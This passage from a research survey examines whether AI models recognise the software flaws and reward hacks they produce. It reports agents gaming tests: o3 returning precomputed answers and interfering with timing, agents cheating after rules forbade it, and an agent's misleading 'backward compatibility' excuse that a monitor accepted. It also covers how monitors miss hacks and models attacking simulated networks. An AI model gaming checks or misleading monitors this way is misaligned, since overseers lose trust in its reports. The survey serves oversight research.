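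Zhang and colleagues also varied how much they told the agents about the flaw: nothing, its general category, the category and the title of the original report, or the whole report. Scores rose as agents got more information. So there is a continuous range between finding a flaw and exploiting a known one, and a test's designer decides where on that range each task falls.

### Judging a flaw that somebody else has found

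None of these tests measures recognition alone. Doing that would require giving the model a set of suspected flaws, some real and some not, and measuring how often it told them apart.

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of the evidence up to November 2026, come closer to this distinction than most work on software security. They divide the work into four tasks, two that produce something and two that check it:

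- *Discovering* means reporting flaws that turn out to be real.
- *Validating a flaw* means confirming or rejecting a suspected flaw, and proving it if it is real.
- *Patching* means writing a fix.
- *Validating a patch* means accepting correct fixes and rejecting wrong ones.

The dates do not show AI systems reaching each level of performance at validation before they reached it at discovery or patching, which we would expect if checking came first. By about June 2025, systems could discover and validate flaws without human help, with most of their results correct, and in August they matched experts at both. They reached the same two levels at writing and validating patches in October 2025 and September 2026.

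This is weak evidence against the idea that the ability to check comes first, because many systems validate their own findings before reporting them, so the same system can determine the date recorded for both tasks. Validating a real flaw also includes producing proof of it, such as a working exploit, so the validation category mixes recognition with production.

Lbath and colleagues measure accuracy by the share of a system's results that are correct, because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains. For example, independent security firms assessed 1,752 of Mythos Preview's findings and confirmed 90.6% of them. A maintainer can use this share to judge how much to trust a report. But it doesn't measure how many flaws the system missed, and a cautious system can score well by reporting only the findings it is sure of.

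Limited evidence suggests that recognizing software flaws is much easier than finding them. AISLE, a security startup, claims that some small models that anyone can download recognize several of the flaws Anthropic presented as examples of what Mythos Preview could find. The claim means little without a false-alarm rate, and recognizing a flaw in a preselected example is very different from searching a whole operating system for it. One of Anthropic's examples was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs, and nobody could have known in advance which one would succeed.

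One of the few experiments to report both false acceptances and false rejections tested the AI judge in EVMbench. This judge, GPT-5, compares an agent's report with a description of the known flaw. Peng and colleagues gave it 120 reports that identified the right flaws with small inaccuracies, and 120 that got the flaws wrong. It accepted all of the good reports and three of the bad ones. When the researchers added text to bad reports claiming that they matched the known flaw, it accepted four out of 120. The judge was very accurate, but it had a description of the flaw to check against, which an overseer dealing with a new flaw would not have.

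### Reviewing their own code

Models sometimes introduce security flaws by accident when they write code, so researchers can test whether models recognize their own mistakes. *SecReason* (2026) tested six models and found that, depending on the model, between 13.2% and 35.6% of the programs that did their intended job failed a security test. Mentioning security while reasoning did not reliably prevent these failures.

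*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested both abilities in the same models. The researchers asked five models to write programs for 50 tasks where security mattered. Blain and Noiseux's software found flaws in 64.8% of the 250 programs and proved mathematically that 90 of them contained a flaw that some input would trigger. They then gave 89 of those 90 programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review.

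| Model | Programs it identified as vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 17 of 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 of 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 of 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 19 |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 18 |
| All five | 70 of 89 (79%) |

Blain and Noiseux explicitly asked the models for secure code to test whether they had written insecure code only because nobody had mentioned security. The share of programs with flaws fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%. They conclude that the models can recognize the flaws but do not use this ability when they write code. *SPLASH* (2026) builds on the same idea and proposes detecting flaws in generated code by having a model read the finished program in a separate review.

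This may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it. It included only programs with a proven flaw, 89 in all, so the models had already failed to write secure code in every case. Any success in the review would therefore look like a gap between their ability to review code and their ability to write it securely.

More importantly, the models never reviewed a safe program, so nobody knows their false-alarm rate. If they also flagged half of all safe programs, their score as reviewers, corrected for guessing, would be about 29% (79 minus 50), which is lower than the 35% of programs they wrote without a detected flaw. If they flagged no safe programs, their score would be 79%. The models could therefore be much better at recognizing flaws than at writing programs without them, or slightly worse.

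The same omission affects a comparison with conventional security tools, six of which together caught only two of the 90 proven flaws. Those tools have to avoid constant false alarms on ordinary software, or people would ignore them, whereas the models faced no penalty for raising an alarm. Blain and Noiseux also run the company whose software proved the flaws. The models in the review were already old when the study appeared.

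### Fixes are harder to judge than exploits

Running an exploit can confirm that it works, but a fix has to block every way of using the flaw. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) adds that the fix must leave the program working. Disabling a feature reliably stops attacks on it, but users rarely want to lose the feature.

A bug in the programming language PHP shows how a simple check can mislead. A function that generates a sequence of values crashed on an unusual combination of inputs. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) compares two fixes. Both stopped the crash, but while the developers' fix preserved the function's normal behavior, the other made the function reject some inputs it should have accepted. Both fixes passed the project's existing tests, and only a new test that the developers had written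 to go with their fix revealed the difference.

Le and colleagues collected 112 bugs for which the developers had written such a test. The models' fixes often stopped the known crash but failed the developers' test, and newer models were only slightly better at passing it. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.0, so they are a poor guide to what models can do now, but they show that the choice of check can greatly change the apparent success rate. A fix that removes the symptom but leaves the defect is much like a reward hack.

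More recent models can find and fix many flaws. In CWE-bench, agents got a project and a description of the threats it faced, but no information about what or where the flaws were. The best agent, which ran Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 67% of single attempts. With four attempts per project, at least one succeeded 79% of the time. An overseer would gain those extra 12 points only if it could tell which of the four attempts had succeeded. In CWE-bench, a program checks this using exploits and tests that the benchmark's designers prepared in advance.

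Without such a program, the natural substitute is another model. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues cite evidence that AI judges can agree with one another and still contradict the results of running the code. Agreement between judges therefore doesn't protect against errors. Similarly, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash often accepted the same false basketball scores.

Lbath and colleagues describe patch validation as the least measured of their four tasks. Much of the evidence comes from the companies that built the systems. OpenAI reports that only 0.53% of the fixes from one of its automated pipelines had to be reversed. This low rate is encouraging, but people reverse a fix when they notice a problem, and a fix that leaves the flaw in place may cause no visible problem until someone exploits it.

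The review also cites a benchmark in which an AI judge agreed with a careful human reading on 85% of fixes. Like any overall accuracy figure, this is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the fixes were correct. Lbath and colleagues list developing validators with known error rates as an open problem. Until someone solves it, overseers will often have no good estimate of how many bad fixes an AI judge accepts.

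### Taking over a whole network

Evidence about AI systems' ability to exploit software flaws has changed quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks, where they must find weaknesses and combine them into a complete attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these tests, "The Last Ones", which simulates a small, weakly defended network. AISI reported that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps.

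AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) covers a much harder network, with stronger security controls and no way in deliberately planted by its designers. Both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

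The conditions favored the attacker, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Still, the models did much more than exploit a flaw from a list, since they had to discover a route that the designers had not put there and follow it to the end.

These models still can't break into some targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite".

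Tests of complete attacks cannot show whether AI systems are better at finding flaws or at exploiting them, because an agent must do both to succeed. They do show that defenders can no longer assume a model that finds serious flaws will be unable to exploit them. This also applies to models that anyone can download, such as GLM 5.3, which was released in August 2026. Lbath and colleagues report that it built complete exploits for browser flaws in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview.

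The effect on real attacks is less clear. Organizations published 89,749 vulnerability records between January and October 2026, more than twice as many as in the same months of 2025. Yet for flaws that attackers went on to use, the median time between when a record was published and when the US government listed an attack has stayed at two to five days every year since 2022. Lbath and colleagues suggest that defenders may be coping with the additional flaws, or that attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale, but it is impossible to tell which from the records.

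## Do models recognize the reward hacks that models produce?

Models recognize reward hacks well when the task is short, the instructions are clear and the cheating is blatant. In longer, messier work they miss many hacks, and in one test a model flagged honest runs more often than hacked ones. Models hack tasks even when they can say that the hack is not what the user wanted, so recognizing a hack doesn't stop a model from producing it. Nobody appears to have measured how well one model both recognizes and produces the same hacks, so the size of any generation–verification gap for reward hacks is unknown.

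### Passing a test without doing the task

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes an early case involving GenProg, a system that evolved programs by changing them and keeping the versions that did best on a set of tests. Its task was to produce a program that sorted lists. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. The program passed because an empty list has nothing out of order.

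Anyone who knows what sorting is for can see that a sorted list should contain the same items as the original, but the tests did not check for this. Although running a software exploit can confirm that it works, running this program again would only pass the tests again.

### How often agents take a shortcut

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents take a shortcut that they are free to ignore. The researchers gave agents tables of invented data and asked them to write programs that predict one column from the others. Each agent's goal was to get the best score on a public test set, and it could score its program there any number of times. The researchers also kept a hidden test set on which the shortcut did not work, so a program that scored well on the public set but badly on the hidden one had probably used the shortcut.

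There were three kinds of task, each with its own shortcut:

- In the first, rows come in groups, such as several readings from one device, and the same groups appear in the training data and the public test. The researchers shifted each group's answers by a random amount, which a program cannot predict but can look up. An honest program can explain about 40% of the variation in the answers, and one that uses the lookup can explain about 80%.
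- In the second, the public test contains near-copies of training rows, with identical answers.
- In the third, the answers are coin flips. No honest program can expect to be right more than half the time, so the proper response is to report that there is nothing to find.

Seven agents attempted each task at three sizes, with ten runs under each of two sets of instructions. The second set added a rule against relying on leaked data, duplicates or similar shortcuts. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a reward hack.

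| Agent | All runs | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| Average | 57.1% | 60.2% | 54.0% |

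Kimi K2.5's low rate partly reflects how little work it did. It recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs, and it hacked in 46.8% of the others. The kind of task mattered more than the choice of agent. Agents took the shortcut in 82.5% of runs on the first kind, 72.5% on the second, and only 16.3% on the third.

These rates measure what the agents did, not what they could do. The table doesn't distinguish an agent that noticed the shortcut and declined to use it from one that never noticed it. The rates therefore can't be used to measure the ability to produce exploits when calculating a generation–verification gap.

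They also depend on AI judges. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each read a record of every run, including the agent's actions, the final program and its scores on both test sets. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. A third judge, GLM-5.2, whose model family had no agent in the experiment, flagged 59.5% of runs, close to the other two judges' average of 57.1%. The researchers found no significant sign that either original judge was more lenient toward agents from its own family.

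To check the judges' accuracy, the researchers collected human verdicts on 31 runs, most of them chosen because they were difficult. In the 25 cases where both judges and the human gave a definite verdict, each judge matched the human 19 times. The judges agreed with each other in 23 of these cases, but the human disagreed with both of them in five of those 23. The judges were probably more accurate on ordinary runs, but a sample of mostly difficult runs can't show by how much.

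The judges' instructions also named the planted shortcuts, and the judges could see the score on the hidden test, which an overseer would usually lack. Even so, they had trouble when the finished program contained no obvious trace of a hack. On the coin-flip task, GPT-5.4 flagged 21.0% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 11.7%. In all 41 runs that both flagged on that task, the evidence was in the history of what the agent had tried, not directly in the code it submitted.

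### How well models spot hacks in transcripts

TRACE, a dataset of 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, tests recognition more directly. The conversations average about 26 messages, and 268 of the conversations contain a reward hack while 249 are benign. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, had Claude Opus 4.5 write them. For each hacked conversation, they gave the model one type of hack from a list of 54, which it had to introduce gradually and without making it obvious. Three software engineers then reviewed the conversations and rejected about a fifth.

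The researchers tested how well six models could detect transcripts that contained hacks. The models received a short definition of reward hacking with four examples, but not the list of 54 types that the writer had used. The best of them, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45% when it was given one transcript at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

A detection rate of 45% sounds like a hit rate, but it is a macro F1 score, which also depends on false alarms. Let *H* be the hit rate and *P* the share of flagged transcripts that really contain a hack. The F1 score for hacks is:

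F1 = 2 × *P* × *H* / (*P* + *H*)

The macro F1 score is the average of this figure and the equivalent figure for benign transcripts. Very different detectors can get similar scores. On a mix like the one in TRACE, a detector that guessed at random with even odds would score about 50%, while one that never raised a false alarm but caught only one hack in eight would score about 45%. The second is far more useful, because every transcript it flags contains a hack. Deshpande and colleagues at one point describe the 63% as the share of hacks that GPT-5.2 detected, which does not follow from the score.

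Every transcript Claude Opus 4.5 flagged did contain a hack, but it missed many of the hacks it had written. It seemed better at producing hacks than recognizing them, but the comparison is unfair because the model was told which hack to include when writing and had only a general definition when judging. Writing a hack on request is also different from thinking of one while trying to complete a task.

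Some of the misses may be disagreements about what counts as a reward hack. The list of 54 includes padding a program with comments and writing needlessly slow code. Detectors often classified such code as bad engineering, as many programmers might, and still did when the researchers gave them more explicit instructions.

Other misses are harder to excuse, because detectors often concluded that nothing was wrong when the user in the transcript failed to notice the hack and accepted the work. A typical justification was "the user explicitly accepted this". But a user who has been fooled will also be satisfied, so their approval is poor evidence that the work was honest. Similarly, when the agent admitted a weakness in its work, such as inefficient code, detectors mistakenly took its candor as a sign that the transcript was benign.

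Once the detectors had flagged a transcript, they described some types of hack better than others. Their descriptions usually matched the right type if the agent had tampered with tests or tailored its program to them, with scores between 60% and 95%. They scored between 0% and 40% on hacks that depended on the purpose of the task or on where the agent had got its information.

People did well on both kinds, according to Deshpande and colleagues. The reviewers largely agreed on whether a transcript contained a hack, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. On average they rated the difficulty at about 2.5 out of 5, between a few minutes' work and a quarter of an hour. But the human labels were also the answer key, and the researchers had removed the transcripts that reviewers rejected. Both choices favor people, so the comparison shows that the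 hacks were recognizable but not how far people outperform models.

Models did considerably better when they could compare transcripts. Most of the improvement came from going from one transcript to five, and going to ten added little. Comparison also worked better when more of the transcripts were benign, presumably because the hacks then stood out. It is therefore less useful to an overseer when most agents take the same shortcut, as they did on the first BaitBench task, because the honest runs are then the ones that stand out.

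### Blatant hacks and subtle ones

Judges did much better in EvilGenie, which uses 154 difficult problems from programming contests. Agents could read and change most of the tests, which gave them many chances to cheat. Each judge saw the problem, the agent's final program, and a list of common kinds of reward hack. The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with their own for programs by two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

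On the 145 problems with clear requirements, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors. GPT-5 missed no hacks and raised one false alarm in 290 programs. These results are good evidence that the judges rarely raise false alarms, but much weaker evidence that they reliably catch hacks. The whole set contained 12 hacks, and the agents' hacking rates imply that only about four were on clear problems. A judge that caught half of hacks would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The researchers also reviewed mainly programs that some automated method had flagged, so they could have overlooked a hack that every method missed.

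The other nine problems were ambiguous because their tests contained mistakes or rejected some valid answers. Codex hacked 44.4% of these, compared with 0.7% of the clear ones. Judges also had more trouble with the ambiguous problems. Among 18 programs, GPT-5 missed two hacks and raised two false alarms. In one disputed case, a program computed the right answer and then adjusted the number of decimal places to match the test's expected output. GPT-5 called this a hack, while Gabor and colleagues considered it harmless formatting. Such problems are hard to judge partly because nobody has settled what the right verdict is.

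However, clear requirements are not enough to make hacks easy to recognize. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed the ambiguity by altering the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that identifies prime numbers while a test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. They told the agent to follow the task description and, if the tests were wrong, to stop and explain why. Any program that passes therefore violates the instructions, and no judge is needed to establish this.

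GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these impossible tasks, from large software projects with many files, but only 2.9% of a similar set based on short contest problems. The researchers then asked Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 to look for cheating in transcripts from several agents. The two models caught 86% to 89% of it on the short problems. On the larger projects, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

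Some of the transcripts that the monitors flagged on ordinary, solvable tasks did contain cheating, so the flag rate on those tasks is an upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

Both sets had unambiguous instructions, and the monitors worked from the same prompt, so the drop is probably due to the size of the projects and the subtlety of the hacks. One task asked Claude Opus 4.1 to replace two outdated setting names with new ones. The altered test required the old name to take priority, which defeated the purpose of the change. The agent complied with the test and justified this as "backward compatibility", meaning that older software would keep working. Claude Opus 4, as the monitor, accepted the explanation. In a large project such an explanation can easily be true, so a monitor has to understand the task in some detail to see when it is false. Zhong and colleagues leave open whether the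 agent meant to mislead or had misunderstood its instructions.

These results help reconcile EvilGenie with TRACE. EvilGenie's contest programs are short and have one purpose, and hacks in them tend to be easy to see. TRACE's hacks are spread over long conversations, and their writer was told to make them subtle. The EvilGenie judges also received a fuller list of what to look for. Because all of these factors changed at once, it is unclear how much each contributed to the difference in results.

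A judge's accuracy can depend as much on the records it sees as on its skill. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, assembled 456 human-labeled runs from more than 31,000 agent runs on three public benchmarks. About 69% of the labeled runs contained a reward hack. A model that read only the transcripts caught 35% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. Its verdicts were right 36% of the time, whereas flagging every run would have been right about 69% of the time. The researchers' own system also used records from the testing software, such as what the grader had read and where the score came from, and was 96% accurate.

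In one example, two agents matched the same set of customer records. One worked out the matches from the data, and the other found the hidden answers online and copied them. Both received full marks. A judge comparing their answers with the correct ones could not have told which agent had cheated, however capable the judge was.

### Recognizing a hack and doing it anyway

A model that produces a reward hack may be unable to recognize it, or may recognize it and go ahead anyway. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, gives an example of the second in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a calculation, but the model planned to return a correct answer that the grader had already computed and to interfere with the timing so that its program seemed almost instantaneous. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this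 plan adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

On some other tasks, o3 reliably replied that its hacks were what the user wanted. So it did not disown every plan it was asked about, and its ability to recognize its own hacks varied by task. The ten answers show that o3 recognized one plan as a hack. They would be stronger evidence that it can tell hacks from honest plans if we also had its answers about honest plans, since a question about the user's intentions may itself suggest that something is wrong.

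Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It still hacked in 14 of 20 runs where the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had attempted its tasks, even though cheating could have raised their scores and therefore their pay.

Instructions have had mixed results elsewhere. The rule in BaitBench reduced hacking by only about six percentage points on average, and most of that came from GPT-5.4. On ImpossibleBench's short problems, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but on the larger projects the rate fell only from 66% to 54%. Giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for human help then reduced it to 9%. A model has to notice that something is wrong with the task to use that option properly, so GPT-5 could probably notice the contradiction in many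 of the cases where it would otherwise have cheated. The same option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

BaitBench provides larger-scale evidence. Both judges flagged 681 runs as reward hacks, and another model then classified what the agents wrote about their work.

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 17% |
| Described the shortcut but presented it as a success | 291 | 43% |
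| Raised only general concerns, such as overfitting | 225 | 33% |
| Showed no awareness | 46 | 7% |
| Wrote nothing usable | 6 | 1% |

Prasad and colleagues combine the first two groups and report that agents identified the shortcut or questioned the method in 404 runs, or 59%. But an agent that describes a shortcut as a clever solution has recognized how it works, not that it is a hack. Only the 17% clearly recognized the shortcut as a hack. The true share may be higher, because nobody asked the agents directly.

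The agents' instructions also affected what they wrote. The researchers compared matched pairs of runs in which the agent hacked both with and without the rule against shortcuts. With the rule, the share of agents that explicitly questioned their method rose from 9.7% to 26.5%, but they still submitted the hack.

An agent's comments on its own work may also understate what the same model could recognize in other circumstances. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions, either in a fresh conversation or in the conversation where the model had just produced them. In one test on coding tasks, a model in a fresh conversation would rate a working piece of code higher than a failing one about 99% of the time. The figure fell to 89% when the model rated the code in the same reply in which it wrote it.

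The fall came mainly from inflated ratings for failing code. Simply telling a model that it was the author had little effect, and more reasoning did not reliably help. In another test, models had written insecure code after reading malicious instructions hidden in a project. They were five times as likely to approve the code when the conversation presented it as their own work. Khullar and colleagues studied faulty code and risky actions, so applying their findings to reward hacks is an inference. If the findings do apply, a model could miss its own hack at the end of a task but recognize it later in a new conversation.

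### Could training produce hacks that a model would not recognize?

GenProg shows that a system can produce a reward hack without being able to recognize one. It had no concept of a list or of what its users wanted. It kept whatever scored well, including an empty list. METR makes a similar point about an AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The AI did not know how people meant the game to be played, so it could not have known that it was cheating.

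Language models are different, because they learn a great deal about human intentions before anyone trains them to get high scores. But this training does not require a model to understand why its answer scored well, so it could in principle teach the model a habit that the model would not recognize as a hack in an example.

Some indirect evidence suggests that this happens. Kimi K2.5 showed no awareness of the problem in 16 of its 34 hacked runs on BaitBench. The benchmark also counts a result as a hack if an agent reached it by ordinary trial and error, for instance by making so many attempts that one happened to fit the public test, and an agent can do that without realizing it. However, not mentioning a problem is weak evidence of not recognizing it, and these cases do not show that training was the cause.

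Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, come closer by studying hacks as they emerge in training. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on coding, medical advice and biography writing tasks where hacks could earn a high score, and used monitors to look for them. On the coding tasks, a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its accuracy during training. More capable judges lost less accuracy. Letting a judge reason before its verdict improved one model's final accuracy and reduced another's.

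The main judge, Qwen3 235B, was almost 60 times the size of the model it was monitoring, so a lack of general ability is unlikely to explain its misses. Training can evidently produce hacks that a larger model from the same family fails to recognize. Wong and colleagues didn't test whether the small model could recognize its own hacks, though it would be unsurprising if it couldn't. They also penalized the small model when a monitor flagged it, which favored hacks that the monitor missed.

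Hacks that nobody recognizes are hard to study, because they normally count as successes. METR looked for hacks in a set of runs by an older Claude model, using both an AI monitor and a search for suspiciously high scores. Both methods found the same two hacks, the monitor alone found two more, and the search alone found one more. Both may have missed others. ImpossibleBench avoids this problem because every pass is known to be a hack. On its larger projects, the monitors missed between 35% and 58% of the hacks, and on an ordinary task the missed hacks would have looked like correct solutions.

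## Does the gap last as models grow and are trained?

A generation–verification gap often shrinks as models improve. Newer models gain little from checking their own answers, and a model that trains on the answers it judges best can close its gap within two or three rounds. Developers can try to keep a gap open by putting more effort into checking, as DeepSeek has done for mathematical proofs. But choosing outputs that pass a check favors errors the verifier can't detect.

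### Larger and newer models

The broadest recent comparison is by Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, including sudoku, mathematics and factual questions. They measured how much accuracy would rise if a model kept answering each question until a verifier accepted an answer:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

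This measure corrects for guessing, because a verifier that accepts answers at random, or accepts all of them, has a gain of zero. But a positive gain shows only that the verdicts help identify right answers, and it doesn't put judging and producing on a common scale.

Models gained least when they checked their own answers, and those that answered more accurately did not gain more. The gain was minimal for the newer families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. If they are right, the newer models can still check answers, but have already done most of the checking by the time they answer.

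*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well more recent models judge answers with how well they list every acceptable answer. It tested them with reasoning turned off, which gave them less opportunity to check their work. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each nearly closed the gap on only one of two simple kinds of problem, and both still had a large gap on code. Making a complete list is harder than giving one right answer, so this gap may well outlast the gap between judging an answer and giving one.

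The gain is also smaller for better models because they have fewer errors left to remove. Suppose two models are equally good judges, and each accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones.

| Right answers before checking | Right answers among those accepted | Gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 17 points | 43% |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points | 53% |

The gain is much smaller for the better model, although it removes a larger share of the remaining errors. But this can't fully explain what Lu and colleagues found, because models that answered better were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from them or a model in the same family.

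The last two columns correspond to two measures from an earlier study, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*. For a model *f* that produces answers and a model *g* that judges them, the gap is:

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* filtered by *g*) − *J*(*f*)

Here *J* is the average score of the answers, which equals accuracy when each answer is marked either right or wrong. The relative gap divides the improvement on each question by the largest improvement possible. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models that were current in 2024. On mathematics problems, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used in pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), at least with some checking methods. The absolute gap showed no such trend, and the smallest models had almost no gap.

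The study seems to contradict Lu and colleagues' findings, but it covered only older models that had not been trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. The older model families in their comparison also gained more from checking themselves than the newer ones did.

Some tasks showed no gap. On factual questions, Qwen 2 models of every size gained less than one point from checking, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. On 288 small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a substantial gap, which is surprising because checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The largest Qwen 2 model solved 9%, and filtering its answers would have raised this to about 26%. The smaller models apparently could not reason well enough to check a solution. A gap can therefore appear as models grow, as well as close.

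*FABSVer* (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems and judge their own solutions at the same time. A model with 1.5 billion parameters became notably better at judging than at solving, but the difference was much smaller at 7 billion. These are raw scores, which can overstate how well a small model judges when its solutions are usually wrong.

A gap can also close between one model and the next, as happened within a month for finding and exploiting flaws in Firefox.

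### How a model learns to produce what it can recognize

A model's ability to judge answers can be used to improve the answers it produces. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this process "sharpening". One version works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. The same model scores them.
3. The developer keeps the answer with the best score and discards the others.
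4. The developer trains the model to produce the answers that were kept.

After training, the model is more likely to give an answer on its first try that it previously had to pick out from many. Training brings out "hidden knowledge", or good answers that the model could recognize but seldom produced, without adding new information.

This can work only if the model sometimes produces a good answer. A few dozen samples will probably include an answer that turns up once in 20 attempts, but almost certainly not one that turns up once in a million. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to how rare the best answers are. This result applies to any method that learns only by sampling answers from the original model and looking up their probabilities. A model like the one in Razin and colleagues' theorem, which ranks answers perfectly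 but almost never produces a right one, could hardly close its gap this way. Huang and colleagues also show that methods that seek out unusual answers can sometimes do better.

An example shows why the improvement stops. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 30 of them right. When it judges these answers, it accepts all 30 right ones, rejects 56 of the wrong ones and wrongly accepts the other 14. The developer keeps the 44 accepted answers, 68% of which are right. If training makes the model give right and wrong answers in the same proportions, its accuracy rises from 30% to 68%.

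In the next round, the model judges every wrong answer it gives to be correct, so checking removes nothing and the gap is zero. Nearly a third of the answers are still wrong. The share of its own errors that the model catches has fallen from 80% to zero, even though its judgment of any particular answer hasn't changed. Real models judge answers less consistently, so the process usually takes more than one round.

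Song and colleagues observed something similar when they trained four Qwen 1.5 models on the answers to school mathematics problems that each model judged to be its best. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The answers also became less varied. After training, a model given many attempts at a problem was less likely to get at least one right, perhaps because it had failed to recognize some rare right answers and so learned not to give them.

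Learning from other models can narrow the gap too. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three small models answered each question in turn, and each could see the earlier answers. The last answer served as a reference for training the others. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.2 to 4.3 points, depending on the benchmark, and the gap shrank by 26–40%. The improvement levelled off with repeated training.

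The results of training a model on its own solutions depend heavily on what the developer checks. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) trained a model for five rounds on its own solutions to school mathematics problems, then tested it on harder problems. Its accuracy before training was 45.5%. With no checks, accuracy rose slightly, then fell to 41.4%. With checks on the final answers alone it ended at 46.2%, and with checks on the reasoning as well it reached 51.2%. The share of right answers whose reasoning passed every check also rose. This is weaker evidence of better reasoning, because the training selected solutions that passed those checks, but the higher accuracy on a separate set of problems suggests the improvement was real.

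Training a model to produce better answers doesn't necessarily make it a better judge. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models either to solve math problems or to judge their own solutions. The table shows how accurately they then judged another model's solutions.

| Model size | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
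|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not bring a corresponding improvement in judging. This fits the two smaller models, but the largest model's judging improved almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to judge.

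Training to judge also improved the models' own solutions. Across six benchmarks, the largest model solved 38.4% of problems after learning only to judge, compared with 38.9% after learning to solve. The two smaller models did slightly better after learning to judge than after learning to solve. Training a model as a verifier is therefore likely to make it better at producing answers too.

Further training can also reopen a gap. Davidson and colleagues found that after models learned unrelated facts, they could no longer state earlier facts that they still recognized.

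### A formula for the closing gap

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes how fast self-training closes the gap. It measures ability by uncertainty, which is low when a model gives its answers a high probability. *U*ₛ is the average uncertainty of the answers the model normally gives, and *U*ᵥ is the average uncertainty of the answers it selects after checking several. The gap is *G* = *U*ₛ − *U*ᵥ.

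They assume that both kinds of uncertainty fall faster when the gap is larger:

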